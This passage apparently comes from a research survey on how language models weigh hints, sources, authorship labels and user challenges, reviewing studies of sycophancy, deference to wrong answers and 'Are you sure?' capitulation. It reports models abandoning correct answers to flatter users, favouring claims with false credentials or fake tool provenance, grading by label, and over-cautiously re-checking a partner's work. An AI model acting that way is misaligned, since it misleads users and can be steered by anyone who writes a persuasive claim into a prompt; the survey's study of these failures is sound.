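This shows that such training could produce the pattern, but not that it did so in Qwen or Gemma, whose training records the researchers did not have. They also chose to analyse one stage of the tiny model's training because the results at that stage resembled those of the language models.

### Larger models and wrong answers

The models in these experiments are tiny by current standards. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (Ravikiran and Vohra, 2026) reports a similar test on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3 32B. The test used 5,000 hard multiple-choice questions, a fifth in English and the rest in four Indian languages. For each question, the researchers picked a wrong option at random and added a sentence attributing it to some source. The models answered each version once, with a single letter and no written reasoning.

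The table shows how often each model switched to the named wrong option on questions it had answered correctly without a hint.

| Who chose the wrong option | Claude | Gemma | GPT | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A source that is right 20% of the time | 2.6% | 1.3% | 7.4% | 27.3% |
| A source that is right 50% of the time | 2.1% | 8.8% | 7.0% | 28.2% |
| A source that is right 90% of the time | 20.3% | 58.6% | 9.6% | 25.9% |
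| A subject expert | 37.0% | 66.0% | 17.0% | 37.0% |
| Most people who saw the question | 12.9% | 9.1% | 9.1% | 20.4% |
| A student | 5.4% | 14.5% | 7.4% | 34.7% |
| Another AI assistant | 1.3% | 11.1% | 7.0% | 18.1% |

Gemma and Claude switched much more often when the stated reliability was 90%, while GPT's and Qwen's rates barely changed with the number. A model should give up its answers more often to a source that is right 90% of the time than to one that is right 20% of the time, however sure it is of those answers. Qwen's nearly constant rate therefore can't be appropriate for both sources. GPT switched so rarely that some of its switches may be ordinary inconsistency. The researchers did not report how often the models switched to the same wrong option when the added sentence mentioned no source.

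Every model switched more often for "a subject expert" than for a source with a stated accuracy of 90%. That would make sense if experts were right more than 90% of the time on such questions, but nothing in the prompt indicated that they were. The label may have influenced the models more than the number did. The other labels are harder to rank, partly because the prompt used "guessed" for the student and "chose" for the other sources.

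The large Gemma responded strongly to stated reliability, while the small Gemma responded weakly. Size may be part of the reason, but unlike the large model, the small one reasoned before answering, and its questions had fewer options.

### When a wrong hint is worth following

Ravikiran and Vohra always named a wrong option, but the models had no way of knowing this. Anyone who sensibly follows a source that is right 90% of the time will still be wrong one time in ten. The same was true of the students in Jones and colleagues' experiment who abandoned right answers to follow an advisor with a perfect record. Ravikiran and Vohra therefore say their results measure how stable a model's answers are, and they do not call every switch a mistake.

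Many of these questions have ten options, so the 3 in the formula becomes a 9. If a source is right 90% of the time, its choice multiplies the odds of the named option against any other by 81. A model should then keep its own answer only if it had thought that answer more than 81 times as likely as the named one. GPT got just 46% of the questions in the set right, yet it switched answers on only about 10% of those. It may have been that sure of many of its answers, especially since a randomly chosen wrong option can be quite implausible, but it probably switched too rarely.

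A source that is right 20% of the time makes the option it names only 2.25 times as likely, relative to the others, as it was before. Switching then makes sense only if the model was close to undecided between its own answer and the named one. Claude's and Gemma's very low switching rates therefore seem reasonable. Qwen's 27% would be reasonable only if it had been close to undecided about more than a quarter of the answers it got right.

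Following hints can also make models more accurate overall, because many hints in real prompts are correct. The models got 49.9% of questions right when the extra sentence mentioned no source, 30.0% when an expert had supposedly chosen a wrong option, and 84.9% when the expert had supposedly chosen the right one. By these figures, hearing the expert's answer would raise their accuracy if the expert was right more than about 36% of the time. The threshold would probably be higher in practice, because real experts' mistakes are more plausible than randomly chosen wrong options.

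The threshold also depends on how good the model is at the question. In Kawada and Kellis's arithmetic experiments, a wrong suggestion that was close to the truth raised the models' success on the hardest problems from 0.4% to 15.6%, perhaps because it gave them a rough idea of the answer. On problems they solved 76% of the time without a suggestion, the same kind of suggestion cut their success to 22%. A fixed level of trust in a source would therefore be too low on some questions and too high on others.

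A stated reliability may be false, because anyone who can write into a prompt can add that a source is right 90% of the time. Kawada and Kellis point out that a model cannot tell where a message came from by reading it. In their tests, all nine models adopted a wrong answer more often when the user wrote "my calculator showed" than "I believe the answer is". A model therefore has some reason to discount a high stated accuracy, as people did in Yin and colleagues' speed-dating experiments. It has less reason to ignore a stated accuracy of 5%, because someone trying to promote an answer is unlikely to describe its source as almost always wrong.

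### Sycophancy as updating too far

Researchers often attribute sycophancy to training that rewards models for winning users' approval. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that this explanation overstates the user's role. In their view, models revise their answers in response to all sorts of claims in the prompt, which is usually useful, and they become sycophantic when they give a user's unsupported claim too much weight.

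They tested two Claude models, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, and two versions of GPT-5.6, Terra and Luna, on questions that each model had answered correctly. The prompt attributed a wrong option to the user, an acquaintance of the user, an expert, a textbook or some other source. They used the wrong option that another model had picked as most plausible.

Experts and reference works influenced the models far more than the user's own belief did. The models also followed a source more often as its stated accuracy rose from 20% to 50% and then 90%. When the user and a more credible source backed different wrong options, models that changed their answer usually sided with the source. But the models followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than from an acquaintance.

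Most models also responded nearly as strongly when a user reported a lookup tool's result as when the tool itself returned it. This fits the idea that models respond to how well supported a claim appears, but it also means that a user can give a claim nearly the same influence just by saying it came from a tool.

Shapira and colleagues then tested whether the models would agree with users who could not see the answer. One version of the prompt said that the user would see the model's answer and might reply, and the other said that only a private grader would see it. Both said that the score depended only on factual correctness. A model that agrees to please the user should agree less when the user can't see the answer, but the user's wrong belief had about the same influence in both versions.

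The researchers also checked that the models had registered who would see the answer, by asking them directly and by giving them a separate task in which the best choice depended on the audience.

The private-grader test is good evidence that the models were not adjusting their agreement to the audience, but weaker evidence about where the agreement came from. Training that rewards approval could give a model a general habit of agreeing, which would persist even when there is nobody to please.

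### Why resisting users can mean resisting good sources

If sycophancy is part of a general tendency to update, a model that resists users may also resist sources that deserve to be believed. Shapira and colleagues found this pattern when they compared how often each model adopted a suggestion from the user with how often it adopted one from a source that the prompt presented as trustworthy, such as an expert, a textbook or a tool. On half the questions, the model's first answer was right and the suggestion was wrong, and on the rest it was the reverse.

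Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of the user's suggestions, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. But Opus also adopted only 27% of suggestions from trustworthy sources, compared with 98% for Sonnet, so its lower rate for the user's suggestions does not by itself show that it is a much better model.

Accuracy on these questions would not show which model behaved better, because a model that adopts right and wrong suggestions equally often corrects as many answers as it spoils, whether it adopts 27% or 98% of them. Which behavior is better depends on how often such sources are right in real use. If textbooks and experts are right 90% of the time, Opus rejects a lot of good advice. Sonnet would be right to follow them, but it also gives a user's unsupported opinion a lot of weight.

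Instructions to resist the user's opinions, meant to reduce sycophancy, had the same side effect. They made models less likely to follow trustworthy sources, although they did not mention those sources. Among the four leading models, larger drops in sycophancy went with larger drops in following trustworthy sources, with a correlation of 0.87.

The researchers also looked for a common cause inside two smaller models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Each model has billions of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In each, the researchers identified 1,000 weights that seemed to support sycophantic answers and set them to zero. Sycophancy fell, even on new questions and with new wording, while general abilities hardly changed. But the models also became less responsive to experts, textbooks and tools, including when those sources were correcting a mistake.

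When the team repeated the search using only examples with reliable sources, about a third of the 1,000 weights were the same. Repeating the original search with different examples of sycophancy gave an overlap of 70% to 85%. The two behaviours therefore seem to depend on some of the same weights but not all, so it may be possible to reduce one without reducing the other.

Training can also make a model worse at telling good sources from bad. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Resist, Update, Reject*, trained Qwen2.5 7B to hold its answer under social pressure but accept testimony that contradicted it. Their training examples did not distinguish reliable testimony from unreliable. As they gave more weight to accepting testimony, the model's acceptance of reliable sources rose from 0% to 97%, but its rejection of sources that were no better than a coin flip fell from 85% to 0%. Before this training,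 the model could somewhat tell the two apart, accepting 67% of the reliable sources and rejecting 52% of the useless ones.

### Recognising the better source without using it

A model might ignore reliability because it cannot tell which source is better. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, tested this explanation with 13 models and 500 invented scenarios in which sources disagreed. In one test, two sources gave conflicting reports. One had been right in seven of its last eight reports, and the other in four. The researchers asked each model which source had the better record and, in a separate prompt, which report to believe. They then swapped the records and measured how much the model's choices changed.

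Zhang and colleagues do not treat either choice as correct, because the source with the better record could still be wrong. But the reports were otherwise equally good, so a model should have chosen that source every time. Swapping the records would then change how often it chose each source by 100 percentage points.

| Model | Identified the source with the better record | Change in choices after the swap (points) |
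|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100% | 88 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 33 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 99.5% | 0 |

All six models could identify the better source, but some hardly used this information. GPT-5.4's small change fits its weak response to stated reliability in Ravikiran and Vohra's experiment. It did respond strongly, by 70 points, to whether several reports came from independent observations, and independence is also a good reason to believe them. Other influences were harder to justify. The order of the reports in the text changed Qwen3.5 27B's choices by 44 points, even though the order of the events stayed the same.

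Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) found something similar with real news sites in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*. They asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, then showed them another number attributed to one of 132 sites. How far and in which direction the models moved from their first answer barely correlated with the site's reliability (0.03) or popularity (0.07). Newer models were no better at taking reliability into account.

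These prompts did not include reliability ratings, so the models had only what they already knew about each site. When asked to rate the sites, they gave ratings that correlated moderately (0.41) with the published ones. Their weak response may be partly reasonable, because a site's record on news is weak evidence of whether it would get, for instance, a pupil-teacher ratio from 1984 right.

Models can also detect a bad claim and then use it anyway. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, found that models could spot made-up statistics in isolation but gave them as much weight as valid ones when combining several sources. On logic puzzles, the models Kawada and Kellis tested adopted 93% to 100% of the wrong answers that they had rejected when asked only to check them.

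### Getting models to use what they know

Changing the prompt can make a language model respond more to sources' records. When Zhang and colleagues plainly restated the records and other relevant facts at the end of the prompt, the effect of swapping the records rose from 1 to 26 points in Qwen3.5 27B and from 5 to 14 in Qwen3.6 27B. Organising the same facts by source made little further difference. When they also added a general rule for weighing evidence, which did not give away the answer, the effect rose to about 65 points in both models. In a smaller model, Qwen3.5 9B, the effect stayed below 1 point throughout.

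Ashkinaze and colleagues likewise found that models responded more to a source's reliability when asked to rate the source before answering, but the correlation between reliability and the size of the models' updates rose only to 0.09. The updates correlated much more strongly with the models' own ratings, at 0.46, so part of the remaining problem was that the ratings were wrong.

Yang and Yeung instead trained a model on two-option problems in which a source contradicted the model's answer and stated its own reliability. The preferred response followed the simple rule for accepting advice, which is to switch only when the source's reliability exceeds the strength of the evidence for the model's own answer. The model could not succeed by learning a single cutoff, because a reliability of 75% could justify switching on one question but not on another.

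After this training, Qwen2.5 7B made the right choice 84% of the time, up from 64%. The stronger its own evidence was, the more reliable a source had to be for it to switch, though it still switched somewhat too rarely. Explaining the rule in the prompt, without any training, raised the figure only to 72%.

The trained model handled percentages well, although its training examples used only decimals. But it was right only 43% of the time when the prompt expressed reliability as a count, such as "3 of 4 comparable cases". It also relied on the accuracy a source claimed for itself, even when a separate audit contradicted the claim, so a source could gain influence by exaggerating its record.

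## Language models choosing between a human and an algorithm

Prompts often identify a source only as a person or a machine. Since language models learn from human writing, they might reproduce people's doubts about algorithms. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (Bo, Mok and Anderson, 2026) tested this by adapting two experiments originally run on people. In mid-2024, language models rated human experts as more trustworthy than algorithms but bet on the algorithms too often. In newer models tested in January 2026, the ratings no longer favored humans and the bias in the bets was smaller.

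### Ratings without a track record

The first experiment was based on a 2019 survey by Castelo, Bos and Lehmann and tested eight models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, and a smaller and a larger version each of Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3. Each model rated from 1 to 100 how much it would trust a human expert and an algorithm with each of 27 tasks, such as piloting a plane, diagnosing a disease and recommending music. The prompt gave no information about how well either performed. Each model rated every task 100 times.

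All eight models gave the human a higher average rating. The gap ranged from 5 points for Claude 3 Sonnet to 31 for Llama 3 70B. Five models favoured the human on every task, while the people in the 2019 survey did so on 77% of tasks. The models' gaps also tended to be wider on tasks where people's gaps were wider. Larger models had a smaller average gap than smaller ones (16 points versus 21), but their ratings followed the pattern of people's ratings across tasks more closely.

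The comparison was somewhat unfair to the algorithm. The prompt named a suitable professional for each task, such as a pilot or a cardiologist, but described the alternative only as "an algorithm". The gap in ratings narrowed when the team described an expert algorithm, such as an autonomous driving algorithm, and widened when they described an "LLM agent" (a language model). The human still got the higher rating in both cases. None of these ratings is clearly wrong, because nobody can say how much to trust an unspecified algorithm with a task such as flying a plane.

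### Betting on one of two records

The second experiment adapted the one in which people bet on their own forecasts after seeing an algorithm err. For six of the tasks, models saw ten predictions by a human expert, ten by an algorithm, and the true outcomes. They then had $100 to bet on which would get the next prediction right. One forecaster was 90% accurate and the other 50%, and the human was more accurate in half the prompts. Models had to work out the accuracies themselves. In the paper's sample prompt, the algorithm gets nine of ten predictions about heart disease right and the cardiologist gets six.

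Unlike the ratings, these bets have a right answer. Suppose you have no opinion of either forecaster, then see one get nine out of ten right and the other five. You should be about 97% sure that the first is more accurate. Betting on the second would make sense only if you had already believed, at odds of more than 30 to 1, that it was the better one.

A model that always bet on whichever had the better record would have chosen the algorithm half the time. Overall, the 2024 models bet on the algorithm 70% of the time when the task was to predict students' performance or whether offenders would reoffend. On heart disease, they chose the algorithm 53% of the time and the cardiologist 35%, and expressed no preference the rest of the time.

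Bo and colleagues measure the bias with a relative risk, which is the probability that a model picks the better forecaster when that is the algorithm, divided by the same probability when it is the human. For example, if a model picks the better forecaster in 87 of 100 prompts where it is the algorithm, but only 50 of 100 where it is the human, the relative risk is 0.87 / 0.50 = 1.74. The median relative risk for the two Claude 3 models was 1.74. Across the 48 combinations of model and task, the relative risk was significantly above 1 in 35 and significantly below 1 in three.

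Relative risk can be hard to interpret without the probabilities behind it. Claude 3 Haiku had a relative risk of 66 on reoffending, which means it almost never backed the human when the human was better. A relative risk of 1 can come from a model that always bets correctly or from one that bets at random. GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.1 8B showed little consistent bias, but GPT-4 Turbo mostly chose the better forecaster, while Llama 3.1 8B was guessing.

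### Newer models

In January 2026, the team repeated both experiments with GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of Llama 4. In the ratings, only GPT-5 had an average gap between the algorithm and the human that was significantly different from zero, and it favoured the algorithm. But all six models rated the algorithm above the human significantly more often than the reverse. Both results are possible because a few large gaps can cancel many small ones in the average. If a model rates the algorithm 5 points higher on 20 tasks and the human 15 points higher on the other seven, the average gap is close to zero. The newer models still tended to favour humans on subjective tasks.

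The bets improved a great deal. The table converts the coefficients of the team's statistical models into the chance of a correct bet on a typical task.

| Models and better forecaster | Mid-2024 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller models, algorithm better | 78% | 98% |
| Smaller models, human better | 31% | 93% |
| Larger models, algorithm better | 97% | over 99% |
| Larger models, human better | 68% | 96% |

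In 2024, smaller models typically bet against the human even when the human had the better record. By 2026, the difference between the two conditions had fallen from 47 to 5 percentage points for smaller models and from 29 to about 3 for larger ones. The remaining bias was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06).

The bias shrank less when measured by odds. For smaller models, the odds of a correct bet were higher when the algorithm was the better forecaster than when the human was, by a factor of 7.7 in 2024 and 4.3 in 2026. One explanation is that models rely on the label when they can't identify the better record. Newer models usually can, so they are misled by the label less often. If that is right, the bias could return with longer or more confusing records.

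Choosing the better of two clear track records is also easier than deciding how far to rely on someone. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) gave seven recent models 324 scenarios in which they worked with an imperfect partner. The models had to decide when to delegate, check or help, and each choice had a stated cost. The share of decisions that minimised expected cost ranged from 81% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 99% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Several models responded to evidence in the right direction but were too cautious. In 32 scenarios the best choice was to skip an early test of the partner's work, but Claude Sonnet 5 chose to run it in 29 of them.

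### Whether the answers show trust

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which they show by choosing. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies the distinction to language models by comparing the principles they state when asked general questions with their decisions in specific scenarios. Bo and colleagues treat the models' ratings as stated preferences and the models' bets as revealed ones. They conclude that the 2024 models were inconsistent because the models rated humans higher but bet on algorithms.

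The bets are a weak form of revealed preference, since no model could win or lose $100. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) uses a stricter test, in which twenty models had to perform the tasks they chose. The bets are better understood as a test of whether labels affect how a model compares two records.

The ratings and bets also measure different things. A person might trust cardiologists more than algorithms in general but bet on a particular algorithm that has just outperformed a particular cardiologist. The team's measure of inconsistency does not allow for this. It divides how often a model rated the human higher by how often it bet on the human, and the median for the 2024 models was 2.6. But suppose a model always rates the human one point higher and always bets on the better record. If the human has the better record half the time, the model favours the human in 100% of its ratings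 and 50% of its bets, so it scores 2 without being inconsistent. The bets against humans with better records are stronger evidence of a bias, because they were mistakes whatever the model's ratings.

By 2026, this ratio was below 1 for all six models. Most of the change came from the ratings, which moved towards the algorithm, while the bets moved slightly towards the human.

To check that the labels caused the bias in the bets, the team repeated two of the tasks with both forecasters described as algorithms, named with either the letters "A" and "B" or random strings of characters. With the letters, models chose A 50% of the time overall. With the random strings, seven of the eight models showed no significant preference. This makes it unlikely that some other feature of the prompt caused the preference for algorithms.

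The exception was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which favoured one of the two random strings. The team attributed this to chance, but models often prefer one arbitrary label to another. In *Labels, Sources and Routes*, Satla and Nagaraj (2026) asked 59 model versions to choose between equally good options. A version of Cohere's Command model picked the meaningless label "RV" in 47 of 48 usable answers, wherever it appeared in the list.

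The control also doesn't show which aspect of the labels mattered. The prompt began by saying that "we've built an algorithm" and asked a cardiologist for predictions, which could suggest that the user hoped the algorithm would do well. A model trained to please users might respond to that hope without having any general view of algorithms. The team did not test a version in which someone else had built the algorithm. They use the word "preference" to describe the text that models generate, not anything the models hold.

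### Models as substitutes for human subjects

Some researchers use language models to simulate participants in surveys and experiments, and these results show that such simulations can be badly wrong. In 2024, models would have correctly predicted that people rate human experts above algorithms, but not that people who had seen an algorithm's record would mostly bet on the human forecaster. By 2026, models no longer reproduced the survey result either. Bo and colleagues suggest that as models improve at calculation, they may become less suitable for simulating people, who choose less accurately.

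However, the team compared the 2026 models with people surveyed in 2019. Public opinion of algorithms has become more favourable in recent years, and newer training data may reflect this. The models might therefore resemble people in 2026 better than they resemble the 2019 participants, but testing this would require a new survey of people.

Unlike the human version, the betting experiment had no group that chose before seeing any forecasts, so it doesn't show whether models lose confidence in an algorithm after seeing it err, as people did.

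Models can also resemble people on average but vary much less. *A closer look at how large language models trust humans* (2025) found that models, like people, generally trusted others more when they were described as competent and honest, but the models' simulated trust was more extreme and more consistent than people's. Asking one model the same question 100 times measures the stability of its answer rather than the variation among 100 people.

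### Advice from experts, friends and other models

The rating experiment compared a human expert with an ordinary algorithm, so models may have been responding to "expert" more than to "human". *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (Bajaj and Tiganj, 2026) separated these effects by giving four models yes-or-no questions and telling them that up to nine experts, friends or other language models had all given a particular answer. On reading questions, models gave the wrong answer 37% of the time when nine experts had supposedly given it and 16% when nine language models had. Friends had about the same influence as language models. The pattern was similar for multi-step reasoning and moral questions.

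The researchers then showed models a disagreement between one person and one language model. When a model changed its answer to a reading question in response, it sided with the person 91% of the time if the person was an expert but only 40% if the person was a friend, so being human was not an advantage in itself. This fits Ravikiran and Vohra's finding that a hint from "another AI assistant" made models abandon far fewer right answers than a hint from a subject expert did.

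Bajaj and Tiganj call it harmful when a model follows a wrong answer, but nothing the models were given showed that the experts were right only half the time. If nine experts are each right 80% of the time and err independently, their agreement multiplies the odds that their answer is correct by more than 260,000. A model that treated the prompt as true should nearly always have followed them. But when the correct answer is in a short passage the model has just been given, there is good reason to doubt that nine experts really misread it.

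### Writing labelled as human or AI

Developers increasingly use language models to grade and compare writing, and a label can affect the result. In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) took 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one trivial story in many styles, and had GPT-4 write a version of each. They asked 556 people and 13 models which version better matched the intended style. The table shows how often each group chose GPT-4's version.

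| Labels | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 49% |
| Correct | 48% | 30% |
| Swapped, so that GPT-4's version was called human | 62% | 64% |

Swapping the labels moved people's choices by 14 percentage points and models' choices by 34. The models favoured the label "written by a human" even over "written by an award-winning AI".

One of the styles bans the letter "e", which GPT-4 used nine times in its attempt. Models chose this failed version 29% of the time when it was correctly labelled and 64% when it was labelled human. This shift was a mistake, because the label couldn't change how many times the letter appeared. When a model discussed how well the versions followed such rules under both sets of labels, it argued for a different text 30% of the time after the labels changed.

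In *Label Effects* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026), eight language models rated how far they trusted answers to health questions. All eight rated the same answer higher when it was labeled as human-written. Yet whichever label they saw, they rated answers written by GPT-4o higher than answers written by human professionals. The 40 people in the study showed both patterns too. Authorship could be useful evidence about whether to trust an answer, but the models favored the human label even though they trusted the human-written answers less.

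Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, found almost no such effect in models. They asked 505 people and three models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5) to rate the logic of comments on news articles. People rated fallacious comments at 3.35 out of 5 when they were labelled as human-written, 2.53 when labelled as AI-written, and 2.40 when unlabelled. The models' ratings did not differ significantly between any two labels.

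The type of task may explain some of the disagreement. Models can find a fallacy by reading the comment, but they may rely more on the label when counting letters, which they do poorly, or judging a health answer, which they can't verify from its wording. Haverals and Martin also made models choose between two versions the models liked about equally. A slight preference can change many such choices but might barely change a rating.

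Recent models do show very small effects in ratings. *Same Text, Different Filename* (Popov, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon by having them mark 90 AI-written texts out of 10, changing only the filename given in the prompt. All three gave higher marks when the filename included a person's name than when it included an AI's, but only by 0.11 to 0.13 points on average. The effect on a single text could be larger and go the other way. In an earlier test on four texts written by Popov, Claude Sonnet 5.5 marked one about chess 0.77 points higher when the filename named a rival AI than when it named nobody.

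Models also rate work higher when told it is their own. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models choose sets of ingredients for a story, then rate each other's sets and their own. The same set scored 0.43 points higher (out of 7) when the prompt called it "your own selection" than when it attributed it to "another language model". Who had actually chosen the set made no significant difference.

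Satla and Nagaraj found a smaller effect of this kind, about 0.1 points out of 7 across 40 model versions, and checked whether it affected what models did. They showed 34 of the versions wrong answers and asked for a final answer. The models corrected every wrong answer, whether the prompt attributed it to them or to another model, so the test was too easy to show whether models are slower to correct a harder mistake when they think it is their own.

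## Telling a language model that its own answer may be wrong

If a prompt casts doubt on a source, a model can ignore the source and keep its own answer. But when a user asks "Are you sure?", the doubt is about the model's own answer, and the model has to find a better one or admit that it may not have one. In 2023, two research teams found that this question often led models to replace right answers with wrong ones.

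### "Are you sure?"

*Are You Sure?* (Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues, 2023) tested ten models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, on tasks such as spotting logical fallacies and answering science questions. A scripted user challenged each answer, right or wrong, and the model could then keep or change it. Over 67,640 conversations, the models changed 46% of their answers on average, and their accuracy fell by 17 percentage points.

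The wording of the challenge made a large difference. Models changed 24% of their answers after "Are you absolutely certain about that?" and 57% after "I don't think so, are you sure?". The figure was 47% when the user expressed the same disagreement but also claimed a PhD in linguistics. Open disagreement seems to have mattered more than the credential, although Laban and colleagues conclude that claiming authority is an effective way to sway a model.

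Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, challenged five AI assistants' answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?". Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. The assistants sometimes gave up correct answers even after stating high confidence in them. The researchers think training on human ratings is partly responsible, because raters sometimes prefer a well-written answer that agrees with them to a correct one.

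### How much doubt an objection justifies

Suppose a model assigns 80% probability to A on a four-option question and just under 7% to each of the other options. A reminder that it makes mistakes might reasonably lower the 80% to 60%, but A would still be the best answer by far. General doubt is therefore a reason to hedge or check the work, but not in itself a reason to pick another option.

An objection to this answer is better evidence, because users presumably object more often to wrong answers than to right ones. But A starts out 12 times as likely as any other option, so an alternative becomes the better choice only if the user is more than 12 times as likely to object when that alternative is correct as when A is correct. The scripted users of 2023 objected to every answer, so their objections contained no information, though the models could not have detected this.

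A challenge can still help by prompting the model to recheck its answer, as a notice under a chatbot's answers can prompt a reader to. Whether it helps overall depends on how many wrong answers the model corrects and how many right ones it abandons. Suppose a model gets 80 out of 100 questions right, and a challenge makes it abandon 10% of its right answers and correct 30% of its wrong ones. It loses 8 right answers and gains 6, ending with 78. If it had started with only 60 right, it would lose 6 and gain 12 at the same rates, ending with 66.

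If *a* is the starting accuracy, *f* the share of right answers abandoned and *c* the share of wrong answers corrected, then

change in accuracy = (1 − *a*)*c* − *af*

This is positive when *a* is below *c*/(*c* + *f*), which is 75% in the example. The more accurate a model is, the more selective it has to be about which answers it changes for a challenge to help.

The formula explains why all ten models in Laban's 2023 results became less accurate, even though each changed a larger share of its wrong answers than of its right ones. GPT-4 first answered about 88 of every 100 questions correctly. It then changed about 9 of those answers and 3 or 4 of the 12 wrong ones. Its accuracy fell by 6.4 points, and would have fallen by nearly 6 even if every change to a wrong answer had been a correction.

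### Newer models and very small ones

*Certainty robustness* (Saadat and Nemzer, 2026) followed answers to 200 reasoning and mathematics questions with "Are you sure?" *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (Aamir and Bin Adil, 2026) tested two very small models on trivia with four scripted objections. For comparison, the table scales the results for one of these models, Qwen2.5 1.5B, to 200 questions. The last column gives the starting accuracy below which a challenge would raise accuracy, if the model kept correcting wrong answers and abandoning right ones at the observed rates.

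| Model | Right at first | Abandoned | Corrected | Right afterwards | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 2 | 7 | 174 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 9 | 10 | 132 | 68% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 93 | 40 | 13 | 66 | 22% |

Gemini's accuracy rose even though it started at 85%, because it corrected seven wrong answers and changed only two right answers to wrong ones. That difference could still be chance. Claude's gains and losses nearly cancelled out. But GPT-5.2 went from 133 right answers to 67 on the same questions, so a capable model can still do very badly when challenged.

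The most damaging wording also varies by model. In Aamir and Bin Adil's experiment, Qwen replaced 50% of its right answers with wrong ones when the user simply doubted them, and 38% when the user said the answer was upsetting. For Llama 3.2 1B, the figures were 38% and 52%. A developer who tests one phrase on one model therefore learns little about other phrases or models.

Automatic marking can miss cases where a model gives up a correct answer. If the right answer is Mars and the model replies "You're right, it's not Mars, it's Venus", a program that only searches for "Mars" will mark the reply correct. Aamir and Bin Adil found that this kind of marking made the rate of giving in look about 18 percentage points too low for one model and about 24 points too low for the other.

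All these tests challenged right and wrong answers alike, but real users are more selective. Suppose a model gets 80 out of 100 questions right, and its users challenge 8 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones. Only 44% of the challenged answers are right, well below Claude's break-even point of 68%. Asking "Are you sure?" could therefore lower the same model's accuracy if a program asks after every answer, but raise it if users ask only when something looks wrong.

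### Too sensitive and too stubborn

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, compared models' changes in confidence with those prescribed by Bayes' rule, because a count of changed answers doesn't show how much a model's confidence should have changed. Gemma 3 12B answered 2,000 two-option questions about the latitudes of cities. It then read what another model had supposedly answered and that model's stated accuracy, from 50% to 100%. The researchers calculated Gemma's confidence from the probabilities it gave each option, adjusted to match its accuracy.

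In some versions, the prompt hid Gemma's first answer. Contradiction then changed 85% of its answers. By the simple rule for two options, Gemma should have switched only when the adviser's accuracy exceeded its own confidence, but it switched far too readily:

| Accuracy of the contrary advice | Confidence below which Gemma should switch | Confidence below which it usually did |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
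| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

Gemma usually followed even advice that was no more accurate than a coin flip, unless its confidence in its own answer was at least 77%. Overall, its confidence changed about 2.6 times as much as it should have under Bayes' rule when advice contradicted its answer, but only about 10% more than it should have when advice agreed.

When the prompt showed Gemma's first answer, Gemma changed only 39% of its answers when contradicted. Seeing the answer raised Gemma's confidence in it by about 21 percentage points, even when the other model's answer was missing. Gemma was not simply copying the answer it saw, because when the researchers replaced its right answer with the wrong one on an easy task, choosing the even number from a pair, it usually corrected the error.

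The two biases partly cancel out. After being contradicted, Gemma was on average 30 points too doubtful of its first answer when that answer was hidden from it, and 9 points too confident when the answer was visible. An ordinary chat is more like the second case, because earlier answers stay in the conversation. A model can therefore overreact to criticism and still be slightly too confident in its first answer overall. GPT-4o also showed both biases.

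### Where the objection stands and who makes it

Many experiments on objections change several things at once. For example, a note in the developer's instructions usually comes before the question, while a user's objection comes after it. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (Ni, 2026) tested these factors separately on Qwen3.5 27B. The main test used 300 four-option exam questions that the model had answered correctly in all seven trial runs. When asked them again without any note, the model got 0.9% wrong.

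Ni then added a note naming a tempting wrong option, either alone or with a persuasive false argument. The table shows how often the model answered wrongly, averaged over confident and hesitant notes from two speakers. Nearly all the wrong answers were the option in the note.

| Position of the note | Claim alone | Claim with false argument |
|---|---|---|
| End of the developer's instructions | 11% | 62% |
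| Start of the user's message, before the question | 14% | 67% |
| After the answer options | 22% | 40% |

A bare claim did the most harm when it came just before the model's answer, while an argument did the most harm when it came before the question. A model that has already read an argument may interpret the question in light of it, but Ni did not test this explanation. With independently written prompts, the pattern for arguments held up well (59%, 62% and 37%), but the pattern for bare claims was much weaker (13%, 13% and 15%), so the finding about arguments is more reliable.

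Moving the note from the developer's instructions to the start of the user's message, still before the question, made only a small difference. The note did slightly less harm in the developer's instructions, although one might expect a model to give those more authority.

Who the note was attributed to mattered more. Attributing it to the session organiser or a named professor, rather than to another participant, raised the error rate by about 10 points when the note only made a claim and 25 when it also gave an argument. The error rates for the organiser and the professor differed by less than 2 points. Confident wording raised the error rate by 16 points for a claim alone and 27 for a claim with an argument, compared with wording that said "I think the answer is probably" and admitted doubt.

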